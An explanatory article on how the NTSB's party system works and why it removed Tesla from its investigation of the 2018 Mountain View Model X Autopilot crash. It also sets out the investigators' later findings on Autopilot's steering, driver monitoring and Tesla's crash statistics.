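# The NTSB's removal of Tesla from the Mountain View crash investigation

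## How the NTSB lets companies take part in investigations, and what it forbids them to say

In April 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, removed the carmaker Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash. On 23 March a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot had hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over. Tesla had joined the investigation as a "party", a status that lets a company take part in the fact-finding and in return limits what it may say in public. The NTSB revoked that status after Tesla published crash data and blamed Huang, though Tesla says it withdrew.

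### An investigator and a regulator

The NTSB cannot regulate anyone. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. At the end of an investigation, they vote on the "probable cause" of the accident and issue safety recommendations, which the Secretary of Transportation must answer within 90 days but need not adopt. The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars and can order a recall.

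Both agencies may investigate the same crash. Under the NTSB's investigation rules (49 CFR Part 831), its investigation generally has priority over those of other federal agencies, which have no say in determining the probable cause. The rules describe an NTSB investigation as a fact-finding proceeding "with no adverse parties" that does not aim to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the country but only selected highway crashes, so its customs and nearly all the precedents for Tesla's removal come from aviation.

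### How the party system works

For a major accident, the NTSB sends a team of specialists to the scene. The investigator-in-charge, an NTSB official, runs the investigation and names the organisations that will take part, known as parties, normally at an organisational meeting near the site. An organisation qualifies if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply qualified technical staff to help. A carmaker whose vehicle has crashed usually meets both conditions.

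The rules bar a company from choosing lawyers, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers, as its representatives. Where practicable, the rules also exclude people directly involved in the accident. Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, generally known as the party agreement. The signatory certifies that the purpose of taking part is to assist the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation, and promises to withhold nothing relevant. The signatory also agrees to follow the guidance on conduct attached to the form. The published copy is undated, so the text that Tesla's representative signed may have differed in detail.

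Investigators work in groups. In a highway investigation, one group may examine the vehicle, another the road, and another the behaviour of the people involved. An NTSB investigator chairs each group, and the parties' engineers serve as members. The group records the facts it finds in "field notes", which every member signs before leaving the scene. Members who dispute a point still sign, but write their objection into the notes. The chair then drafts a factual report and the members comment on it, but the chair does not need their agreement. Each party reports anything it learns to the group's chair at once, and the chair passes it to the investigator-in-charge.

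The NTSB needs this help partly because it is small. Its page *The Party System*, last updated in March 2025, lists a staff of about 400 and a yearly load of some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and 500 accidents in other modes of transport. The agency also needs the people who designed a braking system or a piece of software, because they know things about it that no outside investigator could learn in a few weeks. It hardly ever admits outside consultants to its groups in their place. The public benefits too, because a manufacturer whose engineers see the evidence early can start to repair a hazard long before the final report.

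Once the facts are on record, NTSB staff analyse the evidence and draft the report without the parties. A party may submit its own proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations under 49 CFR 831.14, and these go into the public file, but no party may address the board when it meets to decide. This division is deliberate, because a manufacturer has little room to slant an explanation of how its product records a steering command, but it has a strong interest in how the NTSB explains why the car left its lane.

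### What a party may not say

Two texts restrict different kinds of public statements by a party. One of them, the regulation 49 CFR 831.13(c), covers facts. It prohibits parties from releasing "information obtained during an investigation" before the NTSB has made it public, unless the release meets one of several conditions. At the scene, the board member present acts as official spokesperson and gives out only factual information. Parties may not comment on that information just because the board member has disclosed it. Almost any other release of factual information needs the investigator-in-charge's prior approval, including updates to a party's own customers or employees.

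According to the guidance attached to the party agreement, parties must also refrain from "providing opinions or analysis of the accident" to anyone outside the investigation. This is the broader of the two restrictions because it applies regardless of where a fact came from or whether the public already knows it. For example, once the NTSB has published a car's speed at impact, a party may repeat the figure but may not argue that it shows the driver was at fault.

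The limits also end at different times. A company may discuss a fact publicly once the NTSB has published it, subject to the exception for briefings at the scene. Under the guidance, the limits on circulating facts within a company "normally" end when the fact-finding phase is complete. The ban on public comment about possible findings, including the cause, lasts until the board has adopted its final report. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) gives 12 to 18 months as the usual time between the accident and the final vote.

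The NTSB's rule of thumb is that a company may say after an accident whatever it could have said the day before. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers may state how many vehicles they have built, how many accidents the model has had and, in general terms, how the equipment works. They may not characterise how the equipment performed during the accident, suggest that the operator acted wrongly, or insist that their product played no harmful role. The guidance was issued after the Tesla dispute, but Bloomberg's *NTSB Is Said to Have Kicked Tesla Off Fatal Crash Probe*, published on 12 April 2018, already called the rule of thumb "oft-repeated". Tesla was therefore free to keep describing Autopilot in general terms while it was a party to the investigation.

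Parties may share information more freely inside the company, so that confidentiality does not delay repairs. Under 831.13(c)(3), a party may pass investigative information to staff who need it to address a safety issue, but it must tell the investigator-in-charge of any resulting improvement before putting it into effect. This "need to know" exception dates from a revision of the rules that took effect on 31 July 2017, after manufacturers complained that the NTSB's draft would restrict the flow of safety information within their firms. The guidance attached to the party agreement is stricter and does not fit well with the exception. It requires the investigator's approval before information goes beyond the employees taking part in the investigation, so a cautious company would ask first. The NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the notice that explains the revision, restates the agency's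 assurance that it would not prevent a party from giving information to another federal agency that needed it, although the investigator-in-charge should know of the exchange.

### Do a carmaker's own logs count?

A flight recorder goes to the NTSB's laboratory, and the airline is not supposed to read it first. A car manufacturer, however, may hold vehicle logs in the ordinary course of business. Tesla's logs include data on the car's speed, steering, alerts and whether it detected hands on the wheel. Whether the manufacturer may publish such logs depends on the wording of the regulation.

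Section 831.13(a) defines the scope of the rule broadly. It covers any "information related to the accident", anything the NTSB collects or compiles, and anything about the state of the investigation. The prohibition in paragraph (c) is narrower on its face, since it concerns information "obtained during an investigation". A company can argue that it did not obtain its own logs through the investigation, because it would have had them anyway. The NTSB's general counsel gave this argument some support in an October 2008 letter, which stated that records that existed before an investigation began were not subject to the restrictions. When the NTSB was revising its rules, the Kettles Law Firm sent it a copy of the letter and asked it to write this position into the regulation.

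The NTSB did not do so, replying in its 2017 notice that the definition of investigative information had to remain "flexible" because the cause of an accident may lie in events well before the impact. Training and maintenance records that predate the accident may therefore fall under it. Even in a limited investigation, the NTSB wrote, the term could cover information originating "immediately prior to impact", which includes a log of a car's last seconds. The timing of retrieval also matters, because a manufacturer that reads out the data after investigators have started work has, in a plain sense, obtained it during the investigation. Section 831.9(c) reserves to the NTSB all decisions on how and when to extract data from evidence.

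The earlier text of the rule, in the NTSB (2014) edition of the regulations, barred the unapproved release of any "information concerning the accident or incident", wherever a party had got it. The 2017 wording dropped that phrase from the prohibition, but the NTSB's 2024 media guidance still quotes the old version as if it were in force. The agency evidently still reads the rule much as it did before 2017.

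So a company has a respectable textual argument for releasing raw logs, but the NTSB has clearly signaled that it would not accept it, and it would be prudent to ask the investigator-in-charge first. The argument also covers only the data. If a company publishes its logs and adds that they show an inattentive driver, it is analyzing the accident, which the party agreement forbids regardless of who owned the data.

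### Losing party status

No company has a right to be a party to an investigation. 49 CFR 831.11 gives that right only to the Federal Aviation Administration, and the guidance to parties adds the Coast Guard for accidents at sea. The NTSB may suspend or revoke the status of any other party that fails to follow instructions, withholds information, or acts in a way "prejudicial or disruptive to an investigation".

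The NTSB can remove a party from an investigation without a hearing. In the consultation before the 2017 revision, United Airlines proposed that the NTSB should remove a party only after a hearing before a third party, such as a federal judge, and should issue no press statement until then. It also asked for milder sanctions as an alternative to removal. The NTSB declined to adopt a formal procedure. It said that party status is not a property interest that requires due process, and that removal is "a tool of last resort" that it rarely needs. It also said that it warns a party that continues to break the rules before removing it. Part 831 names no fine for an unauthorised statement, so the NTSB has to rely mainly on the threat of exclusion. It can also impose other sanctions, and in 2024 it placed a series of restrictions on Boeing for breaking the same kind of agreement.

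A company removed from an investigation loses its place in the investigative groups, where it could see evidence early and correct the factual record. Peter Goelz, a former managing director of the NTSB, told Bloomberg that such a company is taking itself "out of play in a critical element of the investigation". Since the NTSB revised its rules in July 2017, a removed company also loses the right to submit proposed findings. Any company whose products were involved in an accident could previously submit them, but Section 831.14 now limits that right to parties.

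A company removed from an investigation can still be made to provide evidence. Under 831.9 the NTSB can subpoena testimony and evidence, enforce those subpoenas in a federal district court, and inspect and copy records whatever their date. It has seldom needed subpoenas to get companies to comply. Removal deprives the NTSB of willing help from the people who know the product best, and ends the company's influence on the investigation.

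### The case against the party system

Critics object to that influence. Salon (1999) called the system the NTSB's "glaring weakness" because the agency relies on potential defendants for key information. Defenders answered that when every participant has a conflict of interest, the conflicts offset one another and the findings are balanced. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, took the criticism seriously enough to commission a study from RAND, a research institute. That study, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the arrangement "works well under most circumstances", despite inherent conflicts of interest that could damage the integrity of an investigation or appear to do so. It recommended strengthening the party process rather than abolishing it.

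The Congressional Research Service (2006) told Congress that some experts wanted the NTSB to turn to government laboratories and universities for expertise. It also noted concern that industry was lobbying NTSB officials over the wording of findings. During the consultation on the new rules, a group representing the families of air-crash victims complained that the process was "dominated by industry representatives" with an economic interest in the outcome, and asked for seats of its own.

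The NTSB rejected the request. It saw no conflict of interest, because its investigations are not adversarial and have no legal consequences, and the agency alone analyzes the evidence and determines the probable cause. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later took a similar view in a dispute over access to documents. According to Fox Rothschild's *No FOIA Disclosure* (2021), the plaintiff had argued that parties are too self-interested to count as neutral consultants. The court treated them as consultants anyway, citing the investigator-in-charge's control over them and power to expel them.

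The reply is only partly convincing. Keeping companies out of the analysis does not help much if they have already shaped the facts it uses, and a manufacturer has considerable power to shape them when only it can decode its product's data. The court's reasoning rests on control, not neutrality. The argument that rival interests balance one another is also weaker for road crashes than for air crashes. After an airline crash, the aircraft maker faces the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union. A private motorist has no union, and the rules keep the family's lawyers out. If the manufacturer were allowed to tell the press that the driver was to blame, nobody inside the process would be in a position to answer. The ban on public analysis therefore matters more in a case like Huang's than in most of the aviation cases for which the NTSB developed it.

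### Removals before 2018

The NTSB has rarely removed parties from its investigations. Bloomberg's article on Tesla described two earlier removals, the first of which concerned a flight data recorder rather than public statements. On 29 December 2010, an American Airlines Boeing 757 ran off the end of a runway in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The airline's technicians downloaded the recorder's data before handing it over, although NTSB protocol requires airlines to deliver recorders without reading them. The agency removed American within days. According to AVweb's *Airline Excluded From NTSB Probe*, NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman said that no data were missing or altered, but that the breach of protocol was enough to justify the removal.

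A case from the previous year, which Bloomberg did not mention, is closer to Tesla's. In August 2009 a small plane and a sightseeing helicopter collided over the Hudson River, killing nine people. The NTSB issued a statement implying that an air traffic controller could have warned the plane's pilot. The controllers' union objected that the helicopter had not appeared on the controller's radar until seven seconds after the plane was handed off to Newark airport. Fox News' *NTSB Changes Key Point in Hudson River Crash Report* says the union pressed NTSB staff for a correction over the weekend and also held two press conferences. The NTSB corrected its statement but removed the union from the investigation, even though, as AVweb's *NTSB Clarifies Role Of Teterboro Controller* notes, the agency had come to agree with the union on the facts.

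The second case in Bloomberg's article concerned a UPS cargo jet that crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, in August 2013, killing both pilots. In 2014, before the board had met to determine the cause, the pilots' union issued a press release that linked the crash to fatigue and called for ending cargo airlines' exemption from pilot rest rules. UPS posted a reply with its own analysis. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that neither had consulted the NTSB first. The agency removed both from the investigation. UPS protested that it had kept to facts and was only defending its brand. Its spokesman told Air Cargo World that the NTSB did not dispute those facts and objected only to the lack of notice. He called this a change in how the agency interpreted its rules.

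Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said the agency was severe because a party that publishes its own version puts the others at a disadvantage and makes them "less willing to engage in the process". AIN's *NTSB Reaches Out to Industry on Accident Communications*, published on 15 March 2018, eight days before Huang's crash, shows that the NTSB was still using the case as a warning to industry.

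## From the crash to Tesla's removal, 23 March to 13 April 2018

### The crash and Tesla's first two posts

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old engineer at Apple, was driving to work on US Highway 101 on Friday 23 March 2018. At 9:27 a.m. his Model X hit the end of the concrete barrier that separates the southbound lanes from a carpool ramp to Highway 85 in Mountain View. Two other vehicles were involved, and the Tesla caught fire. Huang died in hospital. A crash attenuator, a buffer that softens an impact, normally covers the end of the barrier, but the state had not yet replaced it after an earlier accident crushed it. The Mountain View Voice (2018) reported that Tesla engineers came to the scene to help firefighters control the battery's temperature.

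On 27 March the NTSB announced that it was sending two investigators. It wrote on Twitter that it was "unclear" whether the car's automated control system had been active, and that it would examine the fire and the safe removal of the wreck. Tesla published its first post the same day. As Korosec (2018) reported in *Behind Tesla’s War of Words With the Federal Agency*, the company wrote that it could not yet retrieve the vehicle logs and did not know what had caused the accident. It promised to share no more details until the investigation was over, out of respect for the family's privacy.

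The post still defended the car. According to Electrek, Tesla said that its owners had used Autopilot on this stretch about 85,000 times since 2015 without any accident it knew of, and it blamed the severity of the crash on the missing attenuator. The trip count was acceptable under the NTSB's rule of thumb because Tesla could have published it the day before the crash. The explanation of the severity was analysis, which the party agreement forbids. But Tesla may not have signed the agreement by then, and the NTSB later complained only about the second post.

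Tesla kept its promise for three days. According to *NTSB 'unhappy' with Tesla over crash disclosures* (Cook, 2018), Huang's brother Will told the television station ABC7 that the car had swerved toward the same barrier "seven to 10 times" on Autopilot and that a dealership could not reproduce the fault. On the evening of 30 March the station broadcast a test ride to the crash site in another Model X, and Tesla published its second post right afterwards. Investors were already worried about production, recalls and the crash, and Tesla's market value fell by more than $5 billion that week (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

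Tesla's second post confirmed that Autopilot had been on, with the following distance set to its minimum. Tesla wrote that the car had given Huang several visual warnings and one audible warning to hold the wheel "earlier in the drive", and had not detected his hands on it in the six seconds before the collision. Tesla added that he had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier, and that the logs showed no action was taken. The rest of the post repeated the point about the attenuator and gave safety statistics for Tesla's cars. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was activated during fatal crash under investigation* reprints the post in full.

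Tesla was allowed to release the statistics, but the ban on releasing facts covered the log data. Tesla could hardly claim to have held these logs independently of the investigation, because it had said on 27 March that it was working with the authorities to recover them from the wreck.

### The NTSB's warning

The NTSB objected on Sunday 1 April. Its spokesman, Chris O'Neil, said the agency was "unhappy with the release of investigative information by Tesla" and expected parties to tell it before releasing information. He also called Tesla "extremely cooperative" with vehicle data. The agency had a practical reason to be polite, since it needed Tesla to decode what the car had recorded. The fuller statement in CleanTechnica's *US NTSB “Unhappy” That Tesla Publicly Released Model X Crash Data* (2018) adds that investigators were looking into "the driver's previous concerns about the autopilot",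 a remark Tesla would have reason to resent.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter the next day. In the tweet, printed by Fortune (2018), he said he respected the NTSB but called it "an advisory body" and pointed out that NHTSA regulates cars. He wrote that Tesla "releases critical crash data affecting public safety immediately & always will". He was right about the NTSB's powers, but Tesla's duty to keep quiet came from an agreement its representative had signed and did not depend on the NTSB having any other authority.

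In a smaller disclosure on 4 April, Tesla told the Mountain View Voice that a search of its service records had found no complaint from Huang about Autopilot, only one about navigation. The records predated the crash, but the NTSB holds that such records can still be investigative information. Tesla was also now disputing in the press a matter that investigators had said they were examining.

Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, spoke to Musk by telephone on Friday 6 April and described the call in a letter that the NTSB (2018) later published. Sumwalt explained the party system, noted that Tesla's representative had signed the agreement, mentioned the earlier release of crash data, and said that the agency typically revokes the status of parties that break the rules. Musk replied that Tesla would like to remain a party, and Sumwalt wrote that this meant "by implication" that it would follow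 the rules. Musk may never have promised this explicitly. He had heard the warning, though, because Tesla said on 12 April that the NTSB had told it it would lose its party status if it made another statement.

An agency spokesman told Bloomberg that Sumwalt had found the call "very constructive" (Beene and Levin, 2018, *Tesla’s Musk, NTSB Chief Talk After Spat Over Fatal Crash Probe*). Tesla commented publicly again on 10 April, the day the article appeared.

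### The statement of 10 April

That Tuesday evening, ABC7 broadcast an interview with Huang's widow Sevonne, his brother, and Mark Fong, a lawyer the family had hired to sue Tesla. Sevonne Huang said her husband had complained that Autopilot steered toward that barrier. Tesla sent the station a reply, which ABC7 Chicago's *Tesla issues strongest statement yet blaming driver for autopilot deadly crash* (2018) prints in full.

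After offering condolences, Tesla used the family's account against Huang. The company wrote that he knew Autopilot was unreliable at that spot but had switched it on there anyway. It said the day was clear, with several hundred feet of visibility, so "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was that he had not been watching the road, despite several warnings from the car. Tesla also denied moral and legal liability, arguing that both require "a broken promise" and that it had broken none. The statement ended with safety claims and the remark that other families were not on television because their loved ones were still alive.

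Tesla's 10 April statement contained very little data. The one fact from the car, that the car had warned Huang several times during the drive, had been public since 30 March. Anyone could look up the weather, and the family's account of Huang's complaints had already been on television. The new material was analysis, consisting of a conclusion about the cause and another about liability. Tesla could therefore have won the argument about who owns a car's logs and still have been in breach.

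There is also a practical reason to treat analysis as more serious. Investigators can complete or correct a published speed or steering angle when they release the rest of the record, but a judgement on the driver is harder to undo, particularly when it comes from the only company able to decode the data and nobody outside the investigation can check it. NTSB investigations also deliberately avoid the question of liability, and a company that argues it in public while its engineers sit in the investigative groups may be suspected of using them to prepare a defence.

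In his letter, Sumwalt called the statement "incomplete" and "analytical in nature" and said that it speculated about the cause. The text supports the first criticism. Inattention might explain why Huang did not correct the car's course, but it cannot explain why the car was heading for the barrier, which Tesla did not address. The statement also omitted when the warnings had occurred, though Tesla's post of 30 March had placed them "earlier in the drive". *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (Korosec, 2018) reported that a Tesla spokesman would not say how many warnings there had been.

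### The second call and the rival announcements

The NTSB learned of the statement from the press on Wednesday 11 April, and Sumwalt told Musk by telephone that day that Tesla was no longer a party. Late that night Tesla announced, "Today, Tesla withdrew from the party agreement with the NTSB". It said it had withdrawn because the agreement barred it from releasing "information about Autopilot to the public" (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*). This overstated the restriction, since a party may describe its product in general terms. Tesla said it would keep giving the NTSB technical assistance.

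On Thursday the NTSB published Sumwalt's letter and a press release. In the release, the agency said that Tesla had disclosed investigative information "before it was vetted and confirmed by the NTSB". That describes the post of 30 March better than the statement that led to the removal, so the letter is the better guide to the agency's reasons. Tesla remained a party to two other California investigations, and Sumwalt wrote in the letter that he looked forward to continuing to work with the company on them. One concerned a Model S that hit a fire truck near Culver City in January 2018 while on Autopilot, and the other a battery fire after a Model X ran into a home near Lake Forest in August 2017.

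Tesla replied the same day with a much angrier statement. It accused the NTSB of caring more about "press headlines than actually promoting safety" and said it would complain to Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, accused Tesla of "reckless disregard of its legal obligations", as Reuters reported in *Tesla lashes out at National Transportation Safety Board* (2018).

Musk said on CBS on Friday 13 April that Autopilot had "worked as described" as a hands-on system and that a year was "way too long" to wait before releasing information. ABC7 News noted in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk speaks on deadly Mountain View crash* (2018) that he did not address why the car had steered into the barrier. By then, no agreement prevented him from publicly analysing the accident further.

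### Did Tesla quit?

Tesla gave two dates for its withdrawal. In its statement on Wednesday, 11 April, it gave the date as "Today". On Thursday it said it had chosen to withdraw "On Tuesday", 10 April, and had then issued the statement about Huang. The second date suits Tesla better because it puts the withdrawal before both the breach and Sumwalt's call. However, Tesla did not mention leaving the investigation in Tuesday's statement, and Sumwalt recorded no notice of withdrawal in his letter.

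The order of events on Wednesday also counts against Tesla. Bloomberg's *Musk Hung Up on NTSB Chief in Testy April Call*, published in May 2018, places Tesla's announcement after the conversation in which Sumwalt removed the company. Reuters noted that the announcement did not disclose the revocation. When Bloomberg first reported the call, citing an anonymous source, Tesla called the description "false", according to Green Car Reports. But Tesla's long statement on Thursday gave no alternative account of what Musk and Sumwalt had said the day before.

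Sumwalt first described the call in public at a dinner for air safety investigators that May. "Best I remember, he hung up on us," he said. The reporter Faiz Siddiqui gave the fullest account in 2025 in *Musk’s Fury Over a Tesla Investigation Foreshadowed His War on Washington*, an excerpt from his book *Hubris Maximus* published in The Washington Post. Later retellings, such as Tangermann's *Elon Musk Lost It on a Call With the Government*, draw on the same excerpt, so they add no independent evidence.

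Siddiqui interviewed Sumwalt and Dennis Jones, then the NTSB's managing director, who had listened on the speakerphone. In their account, Musk was silent for almost ten seconds after hearing that Tesla had broken the agreement. He then argued that the decision to remove Tesla would lead to deaths, said that Tesla's data proved the driver was at fault, and threatened to sue. After 27 minutes he said, "I don't want us to be removed from the investigation." Sumwalt told him it was too late, and the call disconnected.

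If Musk said that, Tesla had not withdrawn on Tuesday and did not want to withdraw on Wednesday. The remark warrants some caution because it surfaced seven years later and both witnesses had worked for the agency. But it is consistent with the letter written within a day of the call, according to which Musk expressed the same wish on 6 April. The hang-up is weaker evidence, since Musk could have ended the call rudely whether Tesla had withdrawn or been removed.

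The evidence strongly favours the NTSB's version, that it removed Tesla and Tesla announced a withdrawal afterwards. Sumwalt summarised the manoeuvre to Siddiqui as "You can't fire me, I quit." Torque News offered a more sympathetic reading at the time, that Tesla knew its statement would end its party status and so in effect withdrew by making it. Tesla's acknowledgement of the warning gives this reading some support, but accepting the risk of a penalty is not the same as resigning, and Musk had asked to stay when he had a chance to leave on 6 April.

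### Tesla's case for speaking early

Tesla may still have had good reasons to speak. Its main argument was that staying silent could lead people to believe wrongly that Autopilot was dangerous. They would then stop using it, and some would die in crashes it would have prevented. Tesla's post of 30 March argued that those crashes go unnoticed, while everyone hears about one like Huang's. The company estimated that if every car in the world were as safe as its own, about 900,000 of the 1.25 million annual road deaths would not happen.

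In the press release that AutoConnectedCar (2018) carried, the NTSB replied that its system already allows for urgent action because parties receive information early so that they can act on a hazard at once. After a helicopter crash in New York, for example, it had issued an urgent safety recommendation on 19 March while the investigation was still under way. Sumwalt added that "uncoordinated releases of incomplete information" do not make transport safer.

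Tesla's argument would be strong if the company had been warning drivers of a danger. It came closest when it reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel, but it could have done that at any time without mentioning Huang. The disclosure that Autopilot had been on did have public value, and it was unflattering to Tesla. According to Bloomberg, the NTSB widened its investigation to cover automated driving after that announcement. But Tesla was helping investigators with the data and could have told them this privately.

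The statistics behind the argument were also weaker than Tesla suggested. Tesla compared one death per 320 million miles in cars "equipped with Autopilot hardware" with one per 86 million miles for all US vehicles, and concluded that its drivers were 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. The Tesla figure includes miles driven with Autopilot off, so it cannot isolate Autopilot's effect. Tesla also cited NHTSA for a 40 percent fall in crashes. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, a later critique, quotes the passage behind that number, which compares airbag-deployment crashes before and after the installation of Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, rather than with Autosteer on and off.

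Tesla's second complaint was that the agreement would prevent it from releasing information "for over a year", which it called unacceptable. It said investigations take 12 to 24 months. The wait is usually much shorter for facts, because a party may repeat what the NTSB has published. The NTSB had said on 1 April that its next update would probably be a preliminary report, generally issued a few weeks after field work ends. The report came out on 7 June, eight weeks after Tesla's removal. Tesla was right that parties must wait until the final vote to discuss analysis.

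The limits on public comment were a real burden for a company under attack. Huang's family and their lawyer were not parties and could say what they liked. Fong asserted on television that Autopilot had misread the lane lines and failed to detect a stationary object, and Tesla could not rebut him without breaking its agreement. According to CNNMoney, the NTSB responded that companies enter these agreements voluntarily. Tesla could have declined to join the investigation and argued its case in public from the first day. It could not reasonably expect both early access to the evidence and the freedom to argue from it publicly.

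The third complaint was that the NTSB had "repeatedly released partial bits of incomplete information" in violation of its own rules while stopping Tesla from "telling all the facts". Tesla gave no examples, and O'Neil declined to comment. The rules restrain parties and leave the release of facts to the agency, so the NTSB could properly speak while Tesla had to keep quiet. But Sumwalt wrote in his letter that the NTSB releases only "verified factual information", and the remark of 1 April about the driver's "previous concerns" seems inconsistent with that. The remark treated those concerns as established when the public evidence for them was the family's word, and Tesla partly disputed them three days later. Tesla had a small point here, but an indiscreet sentence from a spokesman would not justify a public verdict on the cause of the crash.

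The NTSB feared that partial releases would lead to wrong assumptions, and in at least one case they did. Tesla had written in its second post that the warnings came earlier in the drive, but the Mountain View Voice reported that they came "as Huang approached the barrier", which made it sound as if he had ignored an alarm seconds before his death.

Tesla said it would complain to Congress and file a Freedom of Information Act request to learn why the NTSB was focusing on "the safest cars in America". It is unclear whether it did either. Neither Bloomberg's May 2018 report on the dispute nor Siddiqui's account mentions a filing. The NTSB's log of records requests for 2018 should show whether Tesla filed one. The correspondence in MuckRock's *2018 FOIA logs (1)* shows that the agency released the log to a member of the public in 2019.

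## What investigators found after Tesla was removed, 2018 to 2020

### Tesla's claims and the preliminary report

Like Tesla's post of 30 March, the NTSB's preliminary report of 7 June 2018 drew on data from the car, so readers could now compare the two accounts. AI Incident Database's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018) reproduces the NTSB report.

Tesla's most damaging claim was that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the collision. The NTSB confirmed this but added that the car had detected them three times during the last minute, for 34 seconds in all. Huang had held the wheel for more than half of that minute, although Tesla's post could suggest that he had let go long before. The car detects hands by the turning force they apply to the wheel, so it may miss a hand that is only resting there.

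Tesla had also written that the car gave Huang several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive. The NTSB counted two visual alerts and one audible alert during the final period of Autopilot use, which lasted 18 minutes and 55 seconds. All three came more than 15 minutes before impact. Tesla was right that the warnings came earlier in the drive, and "several" may be fair if the car gave other alerts during the three previous periods of Autopilot use on that trip. But on 10 April Tesla cited the warnings to support its claim that Huang had not been watching the road when he crashed, and alerts that old are not evidence of what he was doing as he approached the barrier.

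The claim that Huang had a clear view of the barrier for five seconds and 150 metres is harder to check. According to the preliminary report, the Tesla was following another vehicle until about four seconds before impact. That vehicle may not have hidden the barrier, which stood to the left of the lane, but the logs alone cannot show what Huang could see.

Tesla was right when it said publicly that Huang took no action in the final seconds before the crash. The NTSB found no braking or evasive steering. But Tesla left out that its own system had steered the car out of its lane and then accelerated. According to the preliminary timeline, the car began steering left seven seconds before impact and entered the gore area, the paved wedge between the main lanes and the exit ramp. Its cruise control was set to 75 mph in a 65 mph zone and had been holding the car back behind a slower vehicle. Once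 the Tesla was no longer following that vehicle, it sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last three seconds.

Tesla would not say whether the system had performed as designed, according to Krisher's *Feds* (2018), an Associated Press report. A spokeswoman referred to a company blog post, which said that Autopilot makes crashes less likely but does not prevent all of them.

### Earlier trips past the same barrier

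The NTSB opened its public file on the crash in June 2019 with more than 500 pages of factual material and added about 500 more in February 2020, according to the trade magazine ISHN's *NTSB opens public docket for 2 Tesla crash investigations*. The new pages included evidence on the family's claim that Autopilot had repeatedly steered toward the barrier.

Investigators reviewed 15 days of earlier logs, concentrating on Huang's drive to work. *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020) reports that on 27 February 2018, with Autopilot on and Huang's hands on the wheel, Autosteer turned the wheel six degrees toward the gore area. Two seconds later the wheel moved 1.3 degrees back. Claims Journal (2020) reported on the day of the NTSB's final hearing that the logs also showed a similar event four days before the crash.

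The logs showed two events, fewer than the "seven to 10" that Huang's brother had described, but they covered only 15 days and could not settle the total. The two events do show that the problem was real. Tesla had used the family's account to argue that Huang knew Autopilot was unreliable there. He probably did know, but only because Autopilot had already made the same error, so the evidence both supports Tesla's argument and counts against the company.

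### The probable cause

The board met on 25 February 2020 and unanimously adopted its probable cause. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* states that Autopilot steered the car into the gore area because of "system limitations", and that Huang failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the automation. Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to stop paying attention. The damaged attenuator worsened his injuries. The board blamed the California Highway Patrol for not reporting the damage and the state transportation department for systemic problems that delayed repairs.

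According to the NTSB's announcement, most of which appears in ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations*, Autosteer began turning left about 5.9 seconds and 560 feet (170 metres) before the car reached the attenuator, and detected no force from Huang on the wheel at that moment. The preliminary report had put the start of the turn at seven seconds before the crash, earlier than the period when the car detected no hands on the wheel. The change is small, but it affects whether Huang might have been holding the wheel when the car began to turn. It also supports the NTSB's preference for checking such data before anyone draws conclusions.

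The car's forward collision warning gave no alert, and its automatic emergency brakes did not engage. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020), these systems "were not designed to, and did not, detect the crash attenuator". Investigators traced the steering error to Autopilot's image-processing software, which had failed to keep the car in the correct lane.

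The logs also show why the board called Tesla's monitoring ineffective. During the last stretch of Autopilot use, the car detected no force on the wheel 34.4 percent of the time, or for about six and a half minutes. It issued only the three alerts in that stretch, none of them in the final 15 minutes.

The evidence of distraction was strong but circumstantial. A strategy game called Three Kingdoms was active in the foreground on Huang's phone during the drive. Investigators could not tell from the phone's records how closely he was following the game or whether he was holding the phone. Because the board was relying on these records and his failure to brake or steer, it called the game the "likely" distraction.

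Tesla could find support in much of this. The NTSB agreed that Huang was not paying attention, and it concluded that he would probably have survived if the state had repaired the attenuator. Tesla had said that "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was for Huang not to be watching the road, which is defensible if it means only that an attentive driver would have prevented the crash. But the board's findings on the steering and on driver monitoring both contradict Tesla's suggestion that Huang alone was responsible.

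### The claim that Autopilot cut crashes by 40 percent

The 40 percent figure in Tesla's post of 30 March comes from NHTSA's investigation of a crash in Williston, Florida. Joshua Brown was killed there in May 2016 when the Tesla he was driving on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA closed the investigation in 2017 without finding a defect. In its closing report, it compared the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed before and after Autosteer's installation, and stated that the rate "dropped by almost 40 percent".

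The comparison needed reliable mileage for both periods. According to a footnote in NHTSA's report, quoted in a critique that Safety Research & Strategies posted in February 2019, only about a third of the cars had accumulated mileage before the installation. Quality Control Systems, the consultancy that wrote the critique, obtained the underlying data and found that many mileage figures were missing. A crash rate is crashes divided by miles driven, so counting early crashes but leaving out early miles inflates the earlier rate and makes the later one look like an improvement. For the 5,714 cars with complete figures, the consultancy calculated that the crash rate rose 59 percent after installation.

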